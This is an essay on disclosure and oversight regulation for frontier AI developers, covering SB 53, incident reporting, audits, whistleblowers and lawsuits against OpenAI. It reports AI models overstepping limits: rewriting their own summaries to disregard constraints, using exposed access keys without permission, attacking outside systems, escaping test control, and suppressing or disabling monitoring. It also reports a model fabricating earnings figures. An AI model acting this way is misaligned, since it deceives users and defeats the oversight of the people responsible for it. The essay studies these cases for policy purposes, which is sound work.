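According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI found the problem and what it will do next. That is more than California's statute requires. OpenAI also committed to disclosing cases even when their significance is uncertain, and before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. This commitment is the best part of the framework because California's deception clause applies only once behaviour demonstrates increased catastrophic risk.

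The targets would be a big improvement if OpenAI met them. At least three of the six cases came to light on 25 May. Twelve business days later was 10 June, and OpenAI published those cases more than three months after that.

Some of the six cases sound minor but are still worth knowing about. An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to disregard its normal constraints, placing them in the summaries it used to continue its work. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another model, asked for earnings figures, searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. Neither case caused a death, and neither would obviously be reportable in California, but a developer whose agents also summarise their own work would want to check for the first problem the same day it learned of it.

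The main criticism is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. Gulf News notes that the framework is voluntary and company-run, so outside researchers and governments will still have a limited view of what the company finds. An employee can ask for a case to become public, but senior staff decide, and outsiders can't tell how often they refuse. OpenAI could answer some of this criticism by publishing how many cases employees flag, how many it discloses and why it withholds the rest.

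The lack of a deadline for large investigations is also a problem. OpenAI said that it would have handled the Hugging Face attack as a large investigation, so the most important cases have no deadline. Taking longer is reasonable when a victim needs to fix a vulnerability before anyone describes it. The company could still promise to disclose within a few days that an incident has happened and what kind it is, and to publish the full report later.

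OpenAI presents the framework as a first step. The Indian Express reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### What a list of incidents cannot show

OpenAI correctly cautions that the six reports describe individual instances and do not show how often misalignment occurs. IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour* adds that the company does not present them as a complete account of the cases it knows about. California's complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests. OpenAI itself reported these cases to the state, and the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

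Even a complete count would have to be compared with the number of test runs. If the 80 cases came from 10,000 runs, OpenAI lost control in 0.8% of them. If they came from a million runs, the rate was 0.008%. The count also depends on how closely the company monitors for incidents. Suppose a developer's monitoring improves from catching a quarter of incidents to catching half, while the true number falls from 200 to 160. The reported total rises from 50 to 80, so the company looks less safe even though it had fewer incidents. Developers should therefore report the number of runs and any change in monitoring alongside the incidents.

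### Why pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has half a century of experience with incidents that did no harm. In late 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew on the same approach flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

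The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can call a pilot with questions before they remove the names and add the report to a public database. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation on record cannot use it.

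Pilots report mistakes because reporting is quick and protects their licences, and because they can expect other pilots to learn from the reports. They also know that staying silent is risky, because they are rarely the only witness and a co-pilot, an air traffic controller or a radar record may reveal the mistake.

AI developers lack most of these conditions. California does not shield them from penalties if they report promptly, and lawyers at other companies will have noticed that the number 80 in the state's complaint came from OpenAI's own disclosures. The Office of Emergency Services has no direct stake in punishing anyone, but it can pass incident reports on to other parts of government. Anonymity is also hard to provide. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of an incident may identify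 the company.

The biggest difference may be that when a model misbehaves in an internal test, usually only the developer's logs show it. The wiki episode became known because the agents had left their messages on a public website. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but they will seldom see anything to report, and the office only has to review reports from developers.

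Legislators could copy part of the aviation model by protecting a developer from fines over an unintentional near miss if it reported promptly, nobody outside the company was harmed and it had not had the same problem before. A technical body without enforcement powers could collect the reports, remove details that identify the company as far as possible, and send the lessons to other developers. This protection would have covered the 27 altered summaries but not the Hugging Face attack, just as aviation's protection does not cover accidents.

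Confidential reports would not show how often incidents happen either. NASA warns users of its database that the reports are voluntary and do not measure how common a problem is. Aviation regulators can accept this limitation because they also have flight data, compulsory accident reports and a separate board that investigates crashes. AI regulators have nothing comparable yet, so they depend much more on what companies choose to tell them.

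### Where to set the bar

A law that required developers to report every strange output would give officials more reports than they could study, while one that required reports only after injuries would alert them too late. Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice 10,000 oddities a year, of which 20 are early signs of something dangerous, and the office that receives reports can study 1,000 of them properly. If developers reported every oddity, 9,000 would not be properly studied, and some of the 20 early signs could be among them.

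| What developers must report | Reports received | Warnings among them | Warnings the office can expect to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every oddity | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Unauthorised access or concealment | 800 | 15 | 15 |
| Only events that injure someone | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest bar does almost as badly as the highest, because the office studies only one report in ten and misses most of the warnings. It could catch more by skimming every report and choosing which to study. To catch 15 warnings that way, it would have to choose 7.5 times better than chance, which would be hard for officials who are new to the subject.

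The middle bar works in this example because a developer can quickly check whether a model got into a system without permission and whether it hid what it was doing. Nobody has to judge how much the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the incidents involving Hugging Face, the German wiki and the Australian portal, and officials could have decided for themselves how serious they were.

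The reporting threshold would still miss some warnings. In the example, five of the 20 involve neither unauthorised access nor concealment, and a model's unexpected skill at designing a pathogen might be one of them. Developers could keep a simple log of unusual incidents they do not report, which officials could sample to check whether the threshold is set correctly. The number of reports will also grow as companies run more agents. If the 800 reports became 2,400 and the office did not hire anyone, it could study only 42% of them, so the threshold and the office's budget need to be reviewed together regularly.

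## Checking disclosures and enforcing them

A reporting duty only works if someone notices when a developer breaks it. People can spot violations without agreeing on a risk threshold, because whether a developer has complied with a disclosure law doesn't depend on how dangerous its model is. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer for four kinds of failure.

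| Failure | What the state has to show | What the developer can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing or sending a required document | The document was due and is missing | Whether a thin document is good enough |
| Not following its own framework | What the framework promised and what the company did | What a vague promise meant |
| Making a materially false or misleading statement | The statement, and facts that contradict it | Whether it spoke in good faith and on reasonable grounds |
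| Not reporting a critical safety incident on time | When the company discovered the incident | Whether the event meets the definition |

Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework or system card, but checking most other disclosures requires evidence held inside the company.

O’Melveny, a law firm, notes that SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue could publish nothing and owe no fine under the law itself.

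### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the second failure came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cyber ability, one grade below Critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53 because OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model at that level misbehaving on its own, for example by deceiving its developer, and OpenAI had released the model without them.

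OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts that the model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

An attorney general who took up the complaint would first have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was right. If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the state would have to show that the model was autonomous, using tests that OpenAI designed. The allegation remains unproven, and OpenAI may have intended its reading all along.

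Even so, OpenAI could easily have avoided the argument. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, so a company that finds an ambiguous sentence can fix it before a release.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal things that no document shows, such as a test result the company left out of its report or a safeguard that someone switched off. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the transparency law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates on the company's response.

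The main criticism is that the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintains a company's servers and notices that test agents are reaching the internet may not qualify, because their job isn't to assess risk. Contractors don't qualify, although AI companies use many of them for testing.

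The critics are right about the definition, but "illusion" overstates the problem. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, including a breach of SB 53. So the server engineer has some protection when reporting that the company broke its framework, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no rule. This gap matters a great deal when frameworks are vague and much dangerous conduct is legal. Legislators could close it by protecting anyone who works for a developer, including contractors, whatever their job.

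Illinois will also require anonymous channels and prohibit retaliation, from 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review.

Investigators can discourage whistleblowers without meaning to. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. It asks for the name of everyone at the company who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. A prosecutor has good reason to want witnesses, but an employee deciding whether to write a worried email now has to consider that the company's lawyers may put their name on a list. Alabama could have asked for the concerns first, and for names only with the employees' consent.

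Whistleblowers can also report only what they happen to see, so they cannot reveal that a model is misbehaving if nobody inside the company has noticed.

### Independent evaluators

An outside expert who reads the full risk report can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR did this when it found that Anthropic's first risk report hadn't adequately supported its rating for automated research. An employee might know that a number is wrong, but a review like METR's can show that a conclusion is unsupported even when the numbers are correct.

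Evaluators who work with several companies can also describe common industry practices. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. A reader would struggle to learn that from any one company's system card.

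SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's Code of Practice expects outside testing, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. In the American states, evaluators mostly need a company's invitation, and the company decides what they see and for how long. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies tend to hire evaluators to test the final product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, which an evaluator of finished products might never have seen.

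A developer that picks its own evaluator can also shop around for a favourable review. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a weak report. If the developer quietly consults five evaluators whose judgements are independent, and publishes only the most favourable review, its chance of getting a weak report approved rises from 30% to 83%. To prevent this, a law could require the developer to name its evaluator before it writes the report and to disclose every evaluator it engaged. The law could also let the evaluator publish its review without the developer's approval, leaving out only genuine secrets.

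### Illinois's audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to the National Law Review, the auditor checks whether the company complied with its safety framework. The company publishes a redacted summary, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report. No other state has required such audits. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits nationwide.

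Financial auditors work from accounting standards that say what a company must count as revenue or debt. AI safety auditors have no equivalent standard for "safe", so an honest auditor cannot certify that a model is safe. Auditors can still check a good deal, though less than the word "audit" suggests. For example, they can check compliance with the usable clause on cyberattacks described earlier, under which a company tests each model on 40 hacking tasks and applies extra safeguards if it solves 10 or more.

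| Question | Can the auditor answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the company run the test before release? | Yes, from dated records |
| Was the published score correct? | Yes, by rerunning the test or a sample of it |
| Did the company apply the safeguards it promised? | Yes, by inspecting the system |
| Does the evidence support the company's stated conclusion? | Partly, as an expert opinion with reasons |
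| Is 10 out of 40 the right limit? | No, unless someone supplies a standard |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No |

If a company commits only to "consider further safeguards as appropriate", an auditor could confirm only that someone considered them, and the company would pass easily. A clean audit of a weak framework may therefore mislead the public more than no audit, so the published summary should make clear that the auditor did not assess whether the company's limits were strict enough.

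Accountants have dealt with a similar problem when a business hands its payroll to an outside firm. An auditor can report on whether the firm's controls meet objectives that the firm wrote itself, and the report sets out those objectives so the customer can decide whether they are good enough. An AI auditor could likewise print each commitment next to the finding and list the commitments that were too vague to test. That list might embarrass a company into writing clearer commitments sooner than a regulator could get it to.

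Auditors who check a sample of decisions are more likely to detect repeated breaches than a single one. Suppose a company makes 200 decisions in a year about releasing models or widening access to them, and an auditor examines 20 at random. If 10 of the 200 decisions breached the company's framework, the auditor has a 66% chance of finding at least one breach, but if only one did, the chance is 10%. Because one bad decision may be enough to cause a catastrophe, auditors should examine every decision about the most capable models and sample the rest.

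An auditor also needs trustworthy records, and AI models may interfere with them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. A log with no alerts could therefore mean that nothing happened or that a model disabled the monitoring. Before relying on the logs, an auditor would have to stage some misbehaviour and check whether the logs recorded it.

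### Powers to demand information

A regulator with legal powers can investigate a company without being invited. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, ask for access to a model to run its own tests, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined for that alone.

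This discourages evasion, but officials still have to know what to ask. If the AI Office asks about every incident a company has detected, the company can answer truthfully and still leave out incidents it never noticed. A whistleblower can help by telling officials which document to request.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no comparable power to test models. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under older laws. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta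 sued the company seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta filed the case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. None of the suit's allegations has been proven.

The state's first claim, under its Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, traditionally something like a factory polluting a river. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe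 testing outweighs its social value. The state wants court orders, repayment, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties.

Neither claim arises under SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes in its caption. But its introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like a breach of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another law as unfair competition, so the state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly.

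The state had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. Under SB 53 it can seek a capped fine, while a judge who finds a nuisance can order OpenAI to change how it tests models. It is also doubtful that the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrower scope a mistake. OpenAI now seems to hold a similar view. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

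The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas. The complaint accuses the company of stonewalling. It says OpenAI sent publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that the attorney general's office then appealed for "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward.

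OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office, and would continue to do so. This is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations and OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. But investigators need to know what happened in each incident as well as how many there were. The public cannot tell who is right, but a judge who sees the subpoenas and the answers will be able to.

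On 22 November, Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The accusations were still unproven at that point.

Other states are also relying on older laws. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk.

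### What a violation costs

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue cut-off, and 0.0025% for one with $40 billion. Illinois sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.0075% of $40 billion. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the $40 billion company, the maximum is $1.2 billion.

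Suppose that company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a safeguard its framework requires and releasing a model two weeks early, with a 20% chance of getting caught. At California's maximum for one violation, the expected fine is $200,000. The state would have to prove 250 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the expected fine to match the gain. SB 53 does not say whether one missing safeguard counts as a single violation or a new one every day. At the EU's maximum, the expected fine is $240 million, which far exceeds the gain, although the Commission may fine much less than the maximum.

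The Unfair Competition Law sets a lower penalty, up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but has no overall cap. A court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, calculated in roughly this way, against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a developer's false safety claim amounted to 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $250 million for each defendant. A developer that lies about its safety practices may therefore face larger penalties under this older consumer law than under California's new AI law.

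A scandal could also cost a developer far more than a fine. If it drove away customers who provide 1% of a company's $40 billion annual revenue, the company would lose $400 million a year, 400 times SB 53's maximum fine. Business customers who need to trust a model with their own systems seem the most likely to leave. But reputation is a weak deterrent when every major developer has had similar incidents, because customers have no obviously safer alternative.

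Lawsuits by injured people could cost even more, and disclosure makes them easier to win. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and it often looks at what others in the industry do. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards therefore already carry some legal force. If four developers publish that they cut off their test environments from the internet, a fifth that leaves its own connected will have trouble arguing that the precaution was unreasonable.

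A whole industry can also fall below the standard of care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo the tug lost, and the court held that the owner should have had one. An AI company could likewise lose a case even if its rivals' frameworks were just as thin.

This gives careful companies a reason to publish. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security finding that good records of how an operator governs risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But lawyers worried about liability have a reason to object, because a plaintiff will quote the company's promises against it. Courts could reduce that worry by treating a framework as evidence of what is feasible, without assuming that every departure from it was careless.

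Liability also has limits that publication cannot fix. Someone must first suffer harm and then prove that the model caused it. The largest harms would cost more than any company could pay. The United States caps the liability of nuclear operators for this reason, but as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap does not limit the damage. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $100 billion disaster has no additional financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion one.

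### The constitutional objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985, courts have generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the requirement isn't too burdensome. Courts examine a law much more strictly when it makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

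xAI has made this argument against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. The summaries must cover 12 categories of information (Goodwin, 2026). xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It argues that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

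In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit continues. This preliminary ruling concerns a different law and does not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj says the case is worth following because others could raise the same arguments against later transparency laws. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and have posted the summaries. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI has since challenged Colorado's AI Act as well.

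Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are more worrying for SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. The second requirement resembles SB 53's because both make a company write down how dangerous its own product might be.

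California has decent answers to xAI's arguments. SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the social media laws concerned what people may say online. SB 53 also lets each company define its own thresholds and redact trade secrets, which weakens both arguments. Because the First Amendment does not protect fraud, the ban on false statements should survive even if a court struck down some of the reporting duties.

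A summary of "catastrophic risk" is partly an opinion, and a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated could object to having to write one. Legislators can reduce the legal risk by requiring more facts, such as test scores and incident dates, which are easier to defend in court and for an auditor to check.

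## Whether disclosure is enough

Auditors and prosecutors can push developers to report honestly, but an honest report makes a model safer only if it changes what somebody does. Someone has to read the report and be able to act on it, and the company has to care how that reader acts. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes this as a cycle in which readers use the information in their own decisions and the company changes its conduct once it notices that they do.

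### Factories, restaurants and fine print

After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American factories to report each year how much they released of about 300 toxic chemicals. The law did not limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures from this Toxics Release Inventory in June 1989. James Hamilton studied share prices on the day of publication and found that the average reporting company lost $4.1 million in value. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen the most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

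That fall is limited evidence that disclosure reduced pollution. All the factories started reporting at once, so there was no comparable group that did not report, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The factories also estimated their own releases, and Scott de Marchi and Hamilton found that reported cuts in air pollution did not always match the readings on EPA monitors. A factory could also stop reporting a chemical once its use fell below a cut-off, so its releases appeared to drop to zero. Lori Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The evidence that investors punished the companies whose reported releases most exceeded expectations is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

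Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades in 1998, and cities in the county began requiring owners to display them on different dates. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) used the different dates to estimate the effect of the grades. Inspection scores rose, and restaurants with an A gained about 5.7% in revenue while those with a C lost about 1%. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this study was among the best evidence that disclosure could protect people's health.

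In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reported that the 20% figure did not hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. They found the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. Diners may still have preferred restaurants with an A, but the claim that fewer of them fell ill is now doubtful. Grades can also lose their meaning when nearly every restaurant has an A, as Ho found in San Diego in an earlier study of ten American jurisdictions.

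Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the general case against mandated disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that it usually fails because people do not read disclosures, do not understand them, or cannot use them in an unfamiliar and complicated decision. Legislators keep requiring disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government little. In one study of about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers, only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

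### Who reads about frontier AI

Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticise disclosure to ordinary consumers, few of whom will read a system card. Frontier developers' reports have fewer, more expert readers.

| Reader | How well they read the reports | What they can do | Why the company might care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Unevenly, because few officials have the expertise | Investigate, sue and pass new laws | They can change the rules for the whole industry |
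| Outside researchers | Closely | Publish criticism | Journalists and business customers notice |
| Rival developers | Closely | Copy good tests, or cite weak rules to excuse their own | A company does not want to look worse than its peers |
| Staff | Closely, and they can compare the report with what they see | Object, report a violation or leave | Skilled researchers are hard to replace |

The first condition therefore holds much better for AI than for software licences. The 2026 incidents also suggest that companies care what outsiders think. OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki episode a day after researchers published it and had a reporting framework within two weeks.

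But AI disclosure lacks two advantages of the earlier schemes. Investors could compare factories because they all reported in pounds, but AI developers have no common unit for catastrophic risk. A restaurant owner also learns within weeks whether a better grade brings in customers, while a developer with inadequate safeguards may see no sign of trouble until a disaster.

The ability to act is the weakest of the three conditions. An American official who reads a worrying report can open an investigation or ask for a new law, but the state disclosure laws give nobody the power to stop the model's release. The four main positions on disclosure differ mostly over whether someone should have that power, and when.

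### Disclosure as a starting point

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) that mandated disclosure is the right place to start because technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. METR's eight-hour hacking tier supports his argument, because a law that adopted it in August 2025 would have been outdated within a year. A law that lets developers set their own thresholds avoids this problem.

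An approval system has a similar problem. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* opposes a scheme in which the government would monitor independent tests of a model before its release, as it does for drugs. Some in the Trump administration wanted this scheme after Anthropic announced Mythos. AEI objects that a drug stays the same after approval and doctors test it against a particular disease, while developers keep changing their models and customers use them for thousands of purposes that no trial could cover.

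This position is also gaining support. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, along with the laws in three states, as part of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) would also hold every published framework to minimum federal standards of adequacy. Developers could still choose their methods, but a framework with many commitments qualified by "as appropriate" might fail to meet the standards.

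Ziosi and her co-authors, in the Carnegie guide to SB 53, write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that serious incidents reach the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Those who support starting with disclosure need a reason to think that these further steps will come in time.

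### The case for a power to block

Anthropic proposed a disclosure law in 2025 as an interim step. A year later, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The company pointed to the speed of progress, noting that models could barely write code a few years earlier, while in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic wants governments to have legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

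The best argument for this is a gap in the existing laws. A developer could publish an honest report of a serious danger, release the model the same day and still comply with SB 53, as long as its own framework did not forbid the release. In the earlier value-of-information example, an official could restrict a model after reading the report, but no state disclosure law gives an official that power.

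A government might still block a model even if the law left out the power to do so. The export directive that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 came without a systematic evaluation. A statute that set out who may block a model, on what evidence and for how long could protect developers as well as the public. Anthropic would benefit from that protection, as would its competitors.

Officials with the power to block a model could block a useful one by mistake or favour a politically connected company. A block also achieves less if a foreign developer releases a similar model, and it comes too late once people have downloaded the model's weights.

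### Leaving it to the companies

The White House has taken a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord is a single page and asks each company for four layers of control:

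1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluator.

One argument for voluntary standards is that companies can adopt them quickly. The companies agreed to outside assessment and board oversight within weeks of the summer's incidents, and SB 53 requires neither. Illinois has made audits mandatory, but only from 2028. Companies can also revise voluntary standards as soon as they stop working, and companies know more than legislators about what works.

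Opponents of state mandates also argue that they are costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, a figure that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also says that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). That is a fair concern about state AI laws in general, but it hardly applies to frontier laws, which put their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

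The accord is also easy to break. It creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), but the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. None of its four layers requires a company to publish anything, so it does not guarantee that the outside readers who make disclosure useful will have anything to read.

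The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A company that misses the date breaks a promise, but the accord provides no penalty. Earlier promises give little reason for confidence, since six of the twenty Seoul signatories had published nothing by late 2025. The accord's signatories themselves left room for a law, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

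### When a weak law replaces a strong one

Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 and later signed SB 53, which mainly required developers to publish documents. Some critics of the new law feared that legislators would consider the problem solved, and that companies would support a mild law to keep out a stricter one.

A weak disclosure law has displaced stronger requirements before. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule requiring cigarette packets and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. Congress replaced it in 1965 with a law requiring a milder warning on packets only. The law also banned states from requiring any other health statement on packets and kept the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. Tobacco companies later used the federal warnings to defend themselves against lawsuits.

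Colorado's 2024 AI Act imposed duties on companies that used AI for important decisions about people. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued, the governor signed a replacement based on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

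Disclosure laws for frontier AI have so far not kept stronger rules from following. Illinois copied California's disclosure duties and added audits. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and later asked California to strengthen it. Several of the federal bills now before Congress include both disclosure and a power to block models. Nor did SB 53 displace SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed. The critics' argument that disclosure displaces stronger rules is therefore weak for state laws, but it is a strong objection to a federal law that requires only disclosure and stops the states from doing more.

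### What the positions disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about how long it takes to act on what is disclosed. Suppose a legislature needs two years to turn a worrying report into a working restriction. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a preventable disaster at 0.1% accepts a risk of about 0.2% by waiting that long, while someone who puts it at 5% accepts nearly 10%. The first person can reasonably start with disclosure, but the second will want officials to have the power to impose restrictions before the report arrives. Two years is a realistic assumption, because fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect, even though the legislature already had a draft to work from.

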